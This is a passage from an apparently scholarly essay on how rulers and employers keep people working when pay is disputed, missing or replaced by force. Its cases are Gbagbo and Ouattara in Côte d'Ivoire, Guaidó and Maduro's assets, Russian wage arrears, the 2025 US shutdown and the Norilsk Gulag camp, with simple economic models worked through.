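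The takeover seems to have worked for one payday. An unsigned report carried by RTC 89 FM described thousands of civil servants queuing along Abidjan's Rue des Banques for their February salaries, and said the reopened banks were paying 80 per cent of the normal amount. Reopening a branch and paying out cash required clerks and banknotes, but not the consent of a head office in Paris. The banknotes would run out, though, and the central bank in Dakar was not going to supply more. According to the IMF, the state fell behind on March wages, and employees received them in April.

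Ouattara also tried to cut off Gbagbo's income from cocoa. On 24 January he announced a ban on exports, although he had no customs officers at the ports to enforce it. *Report of the Group of Experts on Côte d'Ivoire* (Berkol, Bermúdez-Lugo and colleagues, 2011) found that exports stopped completely and resumed only in late April. The European Union had imposed sanctions that, according to the IMF, effectively closed the ports. Exporters presumably feared losing their foreign buyers and their banks more than they feared Gbagbo. Gbagbo tried to nationalise the cocoa trade on 7 March, but he still needed ships and foreign buyers. Cocoa stayed in port warehouses while the world price reached $3,730 a ton.

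These measures also hurt everyone else in the country, including people who had voted for Ouattara. Food prices rose by 31 per cent during the crisis, and the IMF (2011) later projected that the economy would shrink by 5.8 per cent that year.

Gbagbo had other sources of money that did not depend on the central bank. Berkol and colleagues cited earlier findings that about 50 state agencies had collected levies outside the official budget, and that around $380 million a year in oil revenue was poorly accounted for. They were also investigating reports that aircraft had carried some 125 boxes of banknotes from Abidjan to the western city of Daloa in December and January, supposedly for the central bank. By some accounts, Gbagbo's administration hired about 4,500 foreign mercenaries.

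Gbagbo could also use his physical control of the country against his opponents. In January his forces took over the control centre of the private electricity company. At the end of February his government cut off power and water in the north for nearly a week, and in March it cut them off at the Golf Hotel, Ouattara's headquarters. Ouattara could not keep the water running there, although he had the legal right to withdraw money from the treasury's accounts.

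### Did missing pay weaken Gbagbo's army?

Diplomats and analysts had expected state employees to desert Gbagbo in large numbers once he stopped paying them. By mid-February he still seemed to have met every payroll since the election, according to Fox News' *Ivory Coast's largest bank closes, crisis deepens*. On 17 March Ouattara signed a decree merging the regular forces with the Forces nouvelles into a single army, the Republican Forces. The decree renamed the troops who already followed Ouattara, but Gbagbo's troops stayed under Gbagbo's command.

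On 28 March the Republican Forces attacked across the country. They took the political capital, Yamoussoukro, on the 30th, and the next day they captured the cocoa port of San Pedro and entered Abidjan. The Congressional Research Service's *Côte d’Ivoire Post-Gbagbo* says they met little resistance on the way, because Gbagbo's soldiers deserted or would not fight and some of his top commanders changed sides. It also mentions planned withdrawals and undisciplined militias, but it does not mention soldiers' pay.

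Others blamed money for the desertions. Worldcrunch reported that the men throwing away their uniforms had not received wages "for some time". An analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations took the reported desertions as a sign that Gbagbo was having trouble paying the army. This inference assumes a link between pay and desertion, so it is weak evidence for one.

Missing pay alone is a poor explanation, given the dates. If soldiers were treated like civil servants, they had received most of their February pay, and their March wages were only just falling due when the offensive began. In that case, an average soldier would have lost about a fifth of one month's salary. But Worldcrunch's phrase "some time" suggests that some units had waited much longer, and the surviving budget records for those months are incomplete.

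The places where the army collapsed fit the pay explanation better. With the banks paralysed, the government could pay wages only in cash in Abidjan, according to Worldcrunch. Units outside the city gave way quickly, while the Republican Guard and a security force called Cecos fought on inside it. But Gbagbo had also called his most experienced troops to Abidjan for the final battle. The men he could still pay were among his best soldiers, and probably among the most loyal, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to pay and how much to loyalty.

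Worries about future pay may have mattered more than the money already missing. Suppose a sergeant earns 200 euros a month, and the rival president promises 300 a month to anyone who changes sides but can pay only if he wins. If the rival loses, the sergeant will go to prison, which he considers as bad as losing 5,000 euros. Staying put for a year earns him 2,400 euros, and changing sides is worth as much only if the rival has at least an 86 per cent chance of winning. If his wages stop, the rival needs only a 58 per cent chance. A sergeant who thought the two sides evenly matched would still not join the rival, but he might well go home, because that does not require a bet on who will win.

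Crisis Group reports that part of the regular forces joined Ouattara, part stayed loyal to Gbagbo and part deserted. Cutting off a soldier's wages gives him a reason to stop working for one president, but much less reason to risk his life for the other.

The army chief, Philippe Mangou, changed his mind too quickly for pay to explain it. He took refuge with the South African ambassador on 30 March and was back with Gbagbo by 3 April. The Mail & Guardian reported that Gbagbo's forces had recaptured the state broadcaster in between, so Mangou may have decided that Gbagbo was more likely to survive than he had thought. Somebody may also have threatened him.

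The battle for Abidjan lasted about a week and a half, and the Republican Forces failed several times to take the presidential compound. UN and French helicopters then attacked Gbagbo's heavy weapons, and Ouattara's troops captured him on 11 April. Lack of money probably helped the offensive reach Abidjan by making it easier for uncommitted soldiers to leave, but it did not make the troops around the compound give up. More than 3,000 people died in the five months of the crisis.

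Ouattara's control of the state's accounts did not raise the army that defeated Gbagbo either. The commanders of the Forces nouvelles had run the north for eight years and collected their own taxes. Berkol and colleagues found the commanders' deputies still collecting taxes after the war, officially to pay soldiers in the north. Gbagbo had commanded most of the national army, and after his defeat these commanders, who were Ouattara's allies, controlled much of what was left. Crisis Group warned in August that they played too large a part in the new army and could damage Ouattara's standing if he did not bring them under control.

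### Guaidó's control of Citgo and the gold in London

In Venezuela, the opposition led by Guaidó had no armed force like the Forces nouvelles. Guaidó headed the National Assembly, which the opposition controlled. On 23 January 2019 he declared himself interim president, arguing that Maduro's 2018 re-election was illegitimate and that the presidency was vacant. The United States recognised him the same day, and more than 50 countries eventually did.

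The most valuable asset Juan Guaidó gained through recognition was Citgo, an American refining company owned by Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA. The National Assembly approved new directors, and an American court upheld their authority. Refinery workers in Texas and Louisiana kept their jobs and wages, and their employer remained the same legal entity with a new board. American banks accepted the new board's signatures, and American police would have removed anyone who tried to occupy the offices for Maduro. Guaidó could not get even routine public works done in Caracas, but all five conditions for indirect command held at Citgo.

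Guaidó could not spend Citgo's profits freely because American sanctions restricted what the company could send to its owner, PDVSA. He also needed licences to use other frozen funds, and PDVSA's creditors were trying to seize Citgo to collect their debts.

In Britain, the dispute was over gold that the Bank of England held for Venezuela's central bank. The UK Supreme Court put its value at roughly $1.95 billion. Maduro and Guaidó had each appointed a board for the central bank, and each board claimed the sole right to give instructions about the gold. Maduro's board asked for the gold back and sued when the Bank of England refused, according to NZDRC's *Going for gold*. Like the port's bank, the Bank of England had reason to wait, because a bank that gives gold to the wrong claimant may have to pay twice.

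English judges accept the British government's decision on who is president of a foreign country, and the government had recognised Guaidó as president of Venezuela. In 2020 the Court of Appeal nevertheless left open whether Britain still recognised Maduro as the man actually in charge. BusinessLIVE's *UK court allows part of appeal by Venezuela’s Guaido over central bank* (2021) reported that the Supreme Court rejected that approach as "misplaced" in December 2021. English courts could not question whether Guaidó's appointments were legal under Venezuelan law.

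That did not settle who could have the gold. Venezuela's highest court had struck down the appointments, and Linklaters' *Supreme Court upholds in part the appeal of the Guaidó Board* explains that Maduro's board could still rely on those rulings if they met the English standard for recognition. The Supreme Court sent that question back to a lower court, which sided with Guaidó's board in 2022 but allowed a further appeal (Fountain Court Chambers, *Permission to appeal granted and relief denied in Venezuela gold dispute*, 2022). The gold was still in the vault when Guaidó's interim government ended.

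British recognition of Guaidó was therefore enough to stop Maduro from using the gold, but not enough to let Guaidó spend it. Blocking a payment took fewer people than making one, as in Washington's freeze on foreign aid.

### The soldiers who did not follow Guaidó

A rival claimant's orders can be accepted in one place and rejected in another, because people rely on different authorities to tell them whose orders count. The judges in London asked the Foreign Office, while a customs officer at a Venezuelan port asked a superior who worked for one of Maduro's ministries. Maduro also kept control of the barracks, oil wells, tax offices and state television channels.

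Guaidó offered an amnesty to soldiers who abandoned Maduro. In February 2019 he tried to bring aid across the Colombian border, hoping that troops would let the trucks through, but the troops blocked them. Hundreds of soldiers did cross into Colombia. Although Guaidó had billions of dollars in his name, some of them complained within months that nobody was paying for their lodging, which gave other soldiers little encouragement to defect.

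Juan Guaidó made his most direct appeal before dawn on 30 April 2019, when he appeared near an air base in Caracas with a few dozen soldiers and called on the armed forces to rise up. The opposition politician Leopoldo López, whose guards had let him leave house arrest, was with him. The head of the intelligence service had also turned against Maduro. American officials said that the defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, had agreed to do so too, but he declared his loyalty to Maduro, and no large unit moved. By evening Leopoldo López had taken refuge in an embassy.

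An officer who joined Guaidó too early risked prison, and Maduro's counterintelligence service had already jailed dozens of suspected plotters. Each commander therefore had good reason to wait for others to defect first. Guaidó could promise a pardon and a better salary later, but officers who doubted that he would ever hold power had little reason to value those promises. Hume made the same argument about rewards in general.

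Guaidó did get some money to people inside Venezuela. In 2020 his team used funds frozen in the United States to offer health workers $100 a month for three months through a digital payment service, which Maduro's government tried to block. For many, this was far more than their official salary. They kept working in hospitals run by Maduro's health ministry, which supplied the medicines and appointed the directors. Guaidó's team could not assign shifts or dismiss a nurse, so its temporary payments from abroad were closer to a gift than to a wage.

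Guaidó's claim also weakened abroad. He had based it on the National Assembly, whose term ended in January 2021, and the European Union stopped calling him interim president. On 30 December 2022 his own side's legislators voted 72 to 29 to end the interim government, which had not achieved the change of power it was created for. Guaidó lost his title through this vote, without Maduro having to arrest him. The legislators also set up a committee to manage the foreign assets.

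### Why Maduro lasted longer than Gbagbo

Gbagbo stayed in power for 109 days after the currency union gave Ouattara sole signing rights, and for 79 days after he lost his ally as governor of the central bank. Maduro stayed in power for 2,537 days after Washington recognised Guaidó. Some of the difference came from the money each had left. Gbagbo depended on a currency issued in another country and on cocoa that he could not ship. Maduro's central bank in Caracas could keep issuing bolívars, and PDVSA still sold oil through middlemen to buyers in Asia, usually at a discount. His government also exported gold and let people use dollars for everyday purchases. The economy still declined severely, but these measures brought in enough foreign currency for him to reward the people he most needed.

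Those people included senior officers, who ran state companies and were involved in food imports, mining and oil. Ordinary soldiers did much worse, because inflation had reduced most public salaries to a few dollars a month. Low pay alone does not explain why Gbagbo's army broke up and Maduro's did not. Some Venezuelan soldiers deserted or emigrated, as millions of civilians did, but no organised force was ready to take advantage of their absence. When Gbagbo's soldiers deserted, they left roads open to thousands of armed men who were already marching on Abidjan.

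Outside force eventually decided both disputes, but with different results. On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked Caracas, captured Maduro and flew him to New York to face drug charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president with the support of the armed forces. Guaidó had been living in the United States since 2023. The US government had treated another opposition politician, Edmundo González, as the rightful winner of the 2024 election, but it negotiated with Rodríguez because the ministries and the army obeyed her.

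Ouattara, by contrast, became president in practice as well as in law. Allied troops had occupied Gbagbo's positions and could protect the officials who went back to work for Ouattara. The central bank reopened its Abidjan offices on 26 April, 15 days after Gbagbo's arrest, and the new government quickly paid civil servants, which the IMF credited with helping to restore confidence. Ouattara had held the right to sign for the state's money since December, but he could use it to govern only once the employees it paid could safely take his orders. Venezuelan soldiers could never safely take orders from Guaidó. He could not command them with money and legal title held abroad while their pay, their safety and their orders all came from Maduro's side.

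## Work without pay in 1990s Russia and the 2025 American shutdown

Some of the soldiers who deserted Gbagbo in Côte d'Ivoire may have missed as little as a fifth of one month's pay. In Russia in the 1990s, millions of people went to work for months without receiving their wages, although no guards kept them there. American air traffic controllers and airport screeners worked through a six-week government shutdown in the autumn of 2025. Indirect command can evidently continue for a while after payment stops. How long it continues depends partly on what workers expect to receive later and what else they could do.

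### How much Russian employers owed

Wage arrears, or wages not paid by their due date, spread through Russia after central planning ended. Factories were losing customers, and the government reduced its deficit partly by holding back money it had already budgeted. In the last quarter of 1993 it withheld a fifth of every line of federal spending. *How Late to Pay?* (Earle and Sabirianova 2002) cites official figures showing that some 66,100 firms owed their workers about 50 trillion roubles, or 8 billion dollars, at the start of 1998. The state budget accounted for only about a tenth of this debt.

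Economists have measured wage arrears with a national household survey that asked people whether their main employer owed them money, and for how many months. Earle and Sabirianova included all employees who answered, between 4,166 and 4,716 a year. *To Pay or Not to Pay* (Desai and Idson, 1998) included only people aged 17 to 64 who were currently receiving some pay, and its figures are lower because this excludes many of the worst cases. By 1996 only 61.5 per cent of people with jobs reported receiving any wages. *Contract Violations, Neighborhood Effects, and Wage Arrears in Russia* (Earle and Sabirianova Peter, 2004) added figures for 1998 and 2000. The table shows the average number of months owed among workers with arrears.

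| Year | All employees: share with arrears | Months owed | Paid employees aged 17–64: share with arrears | Months owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 40% | 2.8 | 26% | 2.5 |
| 1995 | 42% | 2.7 | 26% | 2.1 |
| 1996 | 60% | 3.3 | 40% | 2.7 |
| 1998 | 62% | 4.8 | – | – |
| 2000 | 27% | 4.2 | – | – |

Much of the burden fell on the same people year after year. Almost nine in ten of those with arrears in both 1994 and 1995 still had them in 1996. That year, 29 per cent of workers in Moscow had arrears, compared with 82 per cent of workers in agriculture. The sample also included 50 employees of the armed forces, mostly officers and service workers living off base. The state owed wages to 46 of them, but the army did not turn against the government over pay.

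Lack of money does not fully explain the arrears. At firms whose staff had grown by more than a tenth in a year, 54 per cent of workers were owed wages. Managers could earn a good return by paying wages a month late and putting the money into short-term treasury bills, which yielded between 30 and 150 per cent in the mid-1990s.

### Why workers stayed

Russian courts enforced wage claims so weakly that workers who quit generally lost their back pay for good, or at best had to wait until the firm had paid its current staff, according to Earle and Sabirianova. Courts do little to help unpaid workers in some other countries too. In a recent survey of workers in Nigeria, described by the World Bank, about 30 per cent had experienced late or missing wages, but fewer than 1 per cent of those affected had tried to recover them through the legal system.

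Many Russians also had trouble finding work elsewhere. Soviet planners had left behind towns with a single large employer, and moving to another region was expensive. Big enterprises also provided cheap housing, day care, schools and hospitals, and Desai and Idson think most workers didn't want to lose these along with the job. Managers had to give three months' severance pay to anyone they laid off, so it could be cheaper to keep workers employed without paying them.

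Some employers handed out goods instead of money. *The Wage Arrears Crisis in Russia* (Desai and Idson, 1997) found that workers were more likely to receive goods the more their employer owed them, but that the goods reduced the debt only slightly. *Work without wages* (Desai and Idson, 2000) describes how families also got by through informal paid work, selling possessions, producing things at home and taking cash from relatives. But *The well-being of the elderly and wage arrears in Russia* (Richter, 2006) estimated that arrears cut salaries by almost two-thirds in affected households with elderly members and doubled their poverty rate.

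### When leaving becomes the better choice

Suppose a port owes a crane operator 6,000 euros, three months' wages at 2,000 euros a month. Another firm offers her 1,200 euros a month and always pays on time. She expects that over the next six months the port will either settle its debt and pay normally from then on, or pay nothing. If she leaves, she loses the 6,000 euros.

Over six months, the other job would bring her 7,200 euros. If the port pays, staying will bring her 18,000 euros, made up of 6,000 in back pay and 12,000 in new wages. She should therefore stay as long as

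*p* × (*B* + *W*) > *V*,

where *p* is the probability that the port pays, *B* is the back pay, *W* is the future wages and *V* is the value of the other job. At a probability of 90 per cent, staying is worth 16,200 euros. At 50 per cent it is worth 9,000, which still beats leaving, but at 30 per cent it is worth only 5,400 and she should go. The two choices are equal at 40 per cent.

The debt helps to keep her there. If the port owed her nothing, she would leave once the probability of payment fell below 60 per cent. If it misses three more paydays, it will owe her 12,000 euros, and that threshold will fall to 30 per cent. A dishonest employer can therefore keep staff by owing them more, unless their confidence in being paid falls faster than the debt grows.

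Her choice also depends on other employers and the courts. If the other firm had an even chance of paying, its offer would be worth 3,600 euros, and she should stay at the port for any probability above 20 per cent. But if she could claim the 6,000 euros just as easily after leaving, the break-even point would rise back to 60 per cent.

The calculation assumes that she can afford to wait, but a worker with no savings may have to take the worse job because it pays on Friday. The calculation also leaves out habit and loyalty, as does Shapiro and Stiglitz's model of dismissal.

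### How late payment spread from firm to firm

Earle and Sabirianova Peter modelled how a firm's decision to pay wages late depends on what other local employers do. A manager who delays wages gains the use of the money but risks resignations, less effort from workers, strikes and fines. These risks shrink when other local firms also pay late, because workers have less reason to leave or protest if their neighbours are in the same position, and overloaded courts and inspectors punish fewer offenders. Each firm that pays late therefore gives others more incentive to do the same.

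A town's firms might also pay late together because they are all in trouble. To separate the two explanations, Earle and Sabirianova Peter used arrears among public employees, which depended largely on government budgets, to predict the local level of arrears. They then measured how private and other non-budget employers responded. For each extra month's wages that other local employers owed on average, a firm owed its own workers roughly 0.8 to 1 month more.

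A more complex version of the model has two stable outcomes. In one, firms owe less than a month's wages on average, and in the other they owe about nine and a half months' wages. The tipping point between them is 5.5 months in the paper's simulation but about four in its conclusion. Using the simulation's figure, a town that averaged three months would drift back towards punctual payment, while one that averaged seven would fall further behind. The results assume that all firms in a town are alike, and Earle and Sabirianova Peter call them illustrative. *Complementarity and custom in wage contract violation* (Earle and Peter, 2009), the published version, keeps the two outcomes.

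Russia's recovery partly fits this picture. The economy grew quickly from 1999, and in one district the paper singles out, average arrears fell from 4.3 months in 1998 to 1.4 in 2000. In another, they fell only from 11.7 months to 9.9. The second district may have been stuck in the late-payment outcome, or its firms may have been in worse condition.

*Community Norms and Organizational Practices* (Earle, Spicer and Sabirianova Peter, 2004) describes late payment of wages as a practice that communities came to see as legitimate, which affected whether workers quit or went on strike. People may not have approved of it, since in opinion polls Russians considered unpaid wages a worse social problem than low ones.

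### Strikes, resignations and shorter hours

At the peak of the crisis, late wages affected about 70 per cent of the workforce, yet there was fairly little public protest, according to Javeline in *Protest and the Politics of Blame*. She links this to the difficulty of deciding whom to blame. A factory manager could say that customers had not paid, and a customer that depended on state orders could say the same about the government. The unions did not help much. The main federation began the decade with nearly 99 per cent of workers as members, but it had long been subordinate to managers and political authorities, according to Ashwin and Kozina in *Russia*.

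In a survey of 560 industrial and agricultural firms, Earle and Sabirianova Peter found strikes or other protests in only 1.9 per cent of firm-years between 1991 and 1999. This probably understates how often Russians protested, because the survey left out most of the public sector. Desai and Idson report that strikes were most common in coal mining and education, and that Russia lost more working days to strikes in December 1996 than in all of 1995.

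Workers also protested by leaving or by working less. Where other employers paid on time, each month of unpaid wages raised the chance that a worker would be gone two years later by 0.9 percentage points, against an overall rate of 29 per cent. It also cut monthly working time by about an hour and a half, against an average of 148 hours. Both effects shrank as local arrears grew, and disappeared when those arrears averaged roughly nine months.

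This may explain why the two research teams disagreed about resignations. Desai and Idson found that workers owed wages were more likely to change employers by the following year. Earle and Sabirianova, who could identify each worker's employer and so measure moves more accurately, found hardly any effect nationally. After allowing for local conditions, they found that arrears encouraged workers to leave where most firms paid on time and discouraged them from leaving where most firms paid late.

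Managers seem to have known who was likely to leave. Desai and Idson found that workers with poorer job prospects were more likely to be owed wages and went unpaid for longer. The finding is somewhat uncertain, because the same economists had seen signs a year earlier that managers were sparing low-paid workers. But it fits the crane operator's calculation, in which an employer risks less by not paying someone who has no better offer.

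### Controllers and screeners in the autumn of 2025

Earle and Sabirianova Peter contrast Russia's state employees, who kept coming to work as their pay became irregular, with the American practice of shutting the government down during budget disputes. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a shutdown sends only some federal employees home. Those who protect life and property have to keep working. When funding lapsed on 1 October 2025, they included about 13,000 air traffic controllers and 50,000 airport screeners of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA).

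Some controllers stayed away from work before they had missed any pay. On 6 October the control tower at Burbank, near Los Angeles, had nobody on duty for several hours, and controllers elsewhere handled its traffic. Three days later Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, said staff shortages were causing 53 per cent of flight delays, compared with about 5 per cent normally. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was already about 3,500 controllers short of its target, and many controllers worked six-day weeks, so a few absences could slow an airport.

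Air traffic controllers received a reduced pay cheque in mid-October and nothing on 28 October. Some drove for ride-hailing or delivery apps between shifts. On 31 October the FAA reported that almost 80 per cent of controllers were absent from facilities in the New York area, and that nearly half of its 30 busiest facilities were short of staff. The national absence rate must have been much lower, since a rate close to New York's would have closed most of American airspace.

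On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 major airports by 4 per cent so that the remaining controllers could cope. It planned to raise the cut to 10 per cent within a week. Facilities reported 81 staffing shortages on 8 November, and the next day airlines cancelled more than 2,800 flights.

The shortages then eased before the back pay arrived. On 10 November the Senate passed a bill to reopen the government. On 12 November, hours before President Trump signed it, officials froze the flight cuts at 6 per cent because fewer controllers were calling in sick. By 16 November only one facility reported a shortage, and the FAA lifted the restrictions the following day. Controllers may have come back because they expected their wages soon. But Trump had also threatened on 10 November to dock the pay of those who stayed away, and had suggested a $10,000 bonus for those who had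 taken no time off.

The department later awarded that bonus to 776 controllers and technicians for perfect attendance. Even if all of them had been controllers, they would have made up only 6 per cent of the controller workforce. If every controller had been equally likely to miss each of about 30 shifts, 6 per cent with perfect attendance would mean that controllers missed roughly one shift in eleven. The rate of unauthorised absence was probably lower, because people also fall ill, and those with approved leave may not have received the bonus.

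Screeners' absences are harder to trace. Passengers at Houston's largest airport waited up to three hours in early November. The TSA later said about 1,100 screeners had left in October and November, a quarter more than a year earlier. That is only about 2 per cent of the workforce, but the agency has to recruit and train a replacement for each. Duffy said 15 to 20 controllers were retiring a day instead of the usual four, though he had a political interest in making the shutdown look dangerous.

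### The promise of back pay and the ban on strikes

American workers had much better reason than Russian workers to expect their money. A law passed during the previous long shutdown, in January 2019, requires the government to pay federal employees as soon as possible after funding resumes. In October 2025 the White House budget office drafted an argument that the law did not automatically cover employees who had been sent home. The draft did not threaten the claims of employees who were still working, but it may have made some of them less confident of being paid. The bill that ended the shutdown provided back pay for both groups, and Duffy promised controllers 70 per cent of theirs within 48 hours.

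A controller who resigned would still have been owed wages for hours already worked, so unpaid wages did not tie controllers to their jobs as they did in Russia. Controllers had more to lose in future salary and pensions, and few other employers need someone who can direct aircraft. A screener earns less and can more easily find similar pay elsewhere, so a screener who misses a pay cheque has less reason to stay. In the crane operator's choice, *p* was close to one for both groups, but for screeners *V* was closer to the wage. Their immediate difficulty was paying the rent until the money came.

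Striking is a crime for federal employees, punishable by up to a year and a day in prison, and in 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 controllers who had walked out. In 2025 the controllers' union told its members not to join any coordinated action. The law was of little use against individual absences, because a controller who is ill or exhausted should not be guiding aircraft, and supervisors can't easily tell who is pretending. Duffy threatened to dismiss controllers who repeatedly failed to turn up, but the FAA was so short of staff that dismissals would have made the problem worse.

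Most controllers and screeners kept working despite all this. Habit and concern for passengers' safety were probably part of the reason, but neither explains why attendance fell so much further in New York than elsewhere. High rents and the strain of working at some of the country's busiest facilities may have contributed to the larger drop there.

The government still paid some people during the shutdown. In mid-October it used about $8 billion of unspent research money to pay the armed forces, and it found other funds for immigration agents and border guards. It gave priority to many of the people who carry weapons for it, whereas Russia in 1996 had let its officers' pay fall into arrears.

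### The funding lapses of 2026

Congress let funding lapse again for four days from 31 January 2026, which was too short for anyone to miss a full pay cheque. The law that ended it funded the Department of Transportation until the end of September, but it funded the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the TSA, for less than two weeks. From 14 February screeners were working without pay again, while controllers at the same airports received their normal wages.

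This time the screeners had had only three months to rebuild their savings. By mid-March hundreds had resigned, and absences were causing long queues at several airports. At the end of the month the administration paid them from other funds. They had good reason to expect back pay, since they had received all of it after the previous shutdown. The resignations suggest that even a reliable promise of back pay is not enough to keep people working if they cannot keep borrowing against it, or if they expect their pay to stop every few months.

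### Wages that arrive but buy nothing

Employers who pay on time can also lose control of their workers if wages lose their value. In Zimbabwe, official annual inflation reached 231 million per cent in July 2008, and a teacher's monthly salary soon did not cover the bus fare to school. Many teachers stopped going to work or left the country. Limits on cash withdrawals kept people from spending their wages before the money lost its value. In December unarmed soldiers who had failed to get cash from banks in Harare looted shops and attacked street currency dealers.

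In February 2009 a new coalition government began paying state employees, including soldiers and teachers, a flat allowance of 100 US dollars a month. It was a very low wage, but it would still buy something the following week, and many teachers went back to their classrooms.

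## Forced labour and its costs at the Norilsk camp

About a third of a million prisoners passed through the Soviet camp at Norilsk, in Arctic Siberia, between 1935 and 1953. They built a metals complex and then mined its ore. Unlike the Russians who went unpaid in the 1990s, who could quit even if they lost their back pay, the prisoners could not leave. Although the camp's managers could force them to work, they kept adding rewards, and the force itself depended on the cooperation of guards and officials.

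### Workers who came by order

Norilsk has some of the world's richest deposits of nickel, which the Soviet military needed for high-quality steel. Ertz describes in *Building Norilsk* how the ministry of heavy industry avoided developing them. Its head wrote to Stalin that the political police had more experience of building in extremely difficult conditions. In June 1935 the government gave the project to the NKVD, the ministry that controlled the police and, through its Gulag administration, the labour camps.

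Winter temperatures at Norilsk fell below minus 40, so an employer had to offer a great deal to attract free workers. In the late 1940s recruits on three-year contracts started on double pay and later got six months' paid holiday, with free travel. Prisoners needed no such offer because the police sent them. Just over 1,000 arrived in the summer of 1935, and by the start of 1951 there were 92,000.

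Most prisoners did heavy manual work. They dug foundations in frozen ground with pickaxes and moved earth in wooden wheelbarrows. Borodkin and Ertz report in *Coercion versus Motivation* that 90 to 95 per cent of prisoners were ordinary labourers. In construction, 3 to 5 per cent of prisoners had engineering or technical posts, compared with 30 per cent of free workers.

The camp could also set working hours without bargaining over them. In 1942 prisoners in production and construction worked an average of 349 days, and former prisoners remembered shifts of ten to twelve hours. Outdoor work was supposed to stop in extreme cold and wind. Weather records suggest it should have stopped on at least 33 days a year, but in 1946 the average worker lost less than two days to the weather.

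Norilsk was nevertheless less deadly than most camps. In 1942 and 1943, an average of 5.5 per cent of its prisoners died each year, compared with 25 per cent in the camps as a whole. Doctors had selected fairly healthy people for the Arctic, and managers needed them alive to meet production targets.

### Missed targets

The 1935 decree called for a complex that could produce 10,000 tons of nickel a year from 1938. Norilsk reached roughly that output in 1945. In 1936 the builders completed 51 per cent of the planned construction but used 21 per cent more materials than planned. In 1937 they carried out 40 per cent of the planned investment, while costs reached 212 per cent of the budget. The estimated cost of the whole project rose from 515 million roubles in 1938 to 1.3 billion.

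Forced labour was only part of the reason for the extra cost. The government also enlarged the project as geologists found more ore. In 1936 a supply fleet of 40 ships ran late, and only 6,000 of an expected 22,700 tons of cargo reached the settlement nearest Norilsk before winter. After the railway to the river port began working properly in 1938, the builders met that year's reduced investment plan without overspending, although they still relied on prisoners.

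But the planners had also misjudged forced labour. They gave prisoners the same output targets, or norms, as civilian workers elsewhere, although the prisoners had worse tools and a harsher climate. Ertz argues that the NKVD expected to profit by forcing prisoners to be as productive as free workers. The prisoners were less productive, so costs rose far above the plan. The camp could use orders and threats to make them work longer hours, but these could not replace machinery or training.

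### Rations, sentences and wages

A prisoner who refused to work could spend 20 days in isolation or lose the right to letters for six months. Refusal was easy to see, but prisoners also pretended to work or got someone to record work that nobody had done, a practice they called *tufta*. Camp managers therefore tied food to output. Prisoners who missed the norm got smaller rations, and those who exceeded it got more food and better living quarters.

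Managers had to be careful when using hunger to make prisoners work, because an underfed prisoner grew weaker and fell further behind the output norm. In 1937 they moved 400 grams of bread from the basic ration into a bonus that replaced cash rewards. They often rewarded or punished a whole work brigade, so one person's poor work could reduce the others' food. This gave prisoners a reason to supervise each other, and the camp did not have to pay them for it.

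Shortening prisoners' sentences was a cheaper way to reward them than giving them food. In the 1930s prisoners could earn credits towards early release. The NKVD's chief, Lavrenty Beria, abolished the system in 1939 because the best workers were leaving after serving half or a third of their terms. Norilsk brought credits back in May 1950, and its director soon adopted a new scale without waiting for formal approval, which came in the autumn of 1951. Miners who met the norm earned a credit of at least one and a half days for each day worked, and those who exceeded it by more than a fifth earned three days.

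The Gulag introduced regular wages for prisoners in 1950, after years of small bonuses. By 1952, working prisoners at Norilsk received about 225 roubles a month in cash after deductions for food and clothing, roughly 15 per cent of the pay for comparable civilian jobs. Of about 58,800 working prisoners, some 4,900 received more than 500 roubles and almost 2,500 received nothing. One former prisoner recalled that some professional drivers earned up to 5,000 roubles.

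A 1952 inspection report called wages a "major incentive" for most prisoners to produce more, and the camp's deputy director thought that skilled prisoners in particular were working much more efficiently. Borodkin and Ertz (2005) quote these opinions in *Forced Labour and the Need for Motivation* but give no output figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Managers' behaviour is better evidence that force was not enough, because they had to fund the wages from existing budgets, and some camps cut food and clothing to do it. Borodkin and Ertz conclude that administrators throughout the Stalinist camps combined coercion with material rewards.

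### How coercion replaces pay

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer who can use both rewards and force. The employer chooses what to pay, how to punish and how much to spend on "guns", meaning guards, confiscated identity papers, courts that favour the employer and anything else that makes refusal worse for the worker. The worker then accepts the terms or runs away. A worker who accepts chooses how hard to work, and harder work makes success more likely.

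The worker accepts only if

*a*(*w*ₕ − *p*ₕ) + (1 − *a*)(*w*ₗ − *p*ₗ) − *c*(*a*) ≥ *ū* − *g*.

This is the participation constraint, and its symbols have the following meanings:

- *a* is the worker's effort, measured as the probability that the work succeeds.
- *w*ₕ and *p*ₕ are the wage and the punishment after success.
- *w*ₗ and *p*ₗ are the wage and the punishment after failure.
- *c*(*a*) is what the effort costs the worker in fatigue and discomfort.
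- *ū* is the value of the worker's outside option.
- *g* is the harm the employer can do to a worker who refuses or runs away.

The left side is the worker's expected payoff from staying, and the right side is the value of leaving once the employer has made it dangerous. Punishing success or rewarding failure would waste money, so the employer sets *p*ₕ and *w*ₗ to zero.

Suppose a miner could earn the equivalent of 100 euros a week elsewhere. If he works hard, he meets his quota in 80 per cent of weeks, but he needs 20 euros a week to make up for the effort. He will work that hard only if success leaves him 150 euros better off than failure. Without coercion, the employer must pay him 150 euros for each successful week. With no pay for failed weeks, he averages 120 euros a week. Subtracting 20 euros for the effort leaves 100, which matches what he could earn elsewhere, so he is just willing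 to stay.

The employer now hires guards who would do 60 euros' worth of harm to a miner caught leaving, so leaving is worth only 40 euros to the miner. The employer can cut the reward for success to 90 euros and add a punishment worth 60 euros for failure. The difference between success and failure is still 150 euros, so the miner works as hard as before. His expected benefit from staying is 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 60 − 20 = 40 euros, and he stays.

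The employer saves 60 euros in four weeks out of five, or 48 euros a week on average. If one guard costs 300 euros a week and can hold ten miners, guarding costs 30 euros per miner and the employer gains 18 euros. The miner is 60 euros worse off. Coercion therefore moves value from the worker to the employer and destroys some of it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that it always lowers the two sides' combined welfare in their model.

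### When better alternatives reduce coercion

In the model, an employer uses less force on workers who have better outside options, provided the price of the employer's product stays the same. A better outside option makes hard work more expensive to obtain, so the employer settles for less of it. Workers then succeed less often and earn fewer rewards, so coercion saves the employer less in pay. In the example, guards save the employer 48 euros a week on a miner who succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but only 24 on one who succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Guards who cost 30 euros per miner would then no longer be worth hiring.

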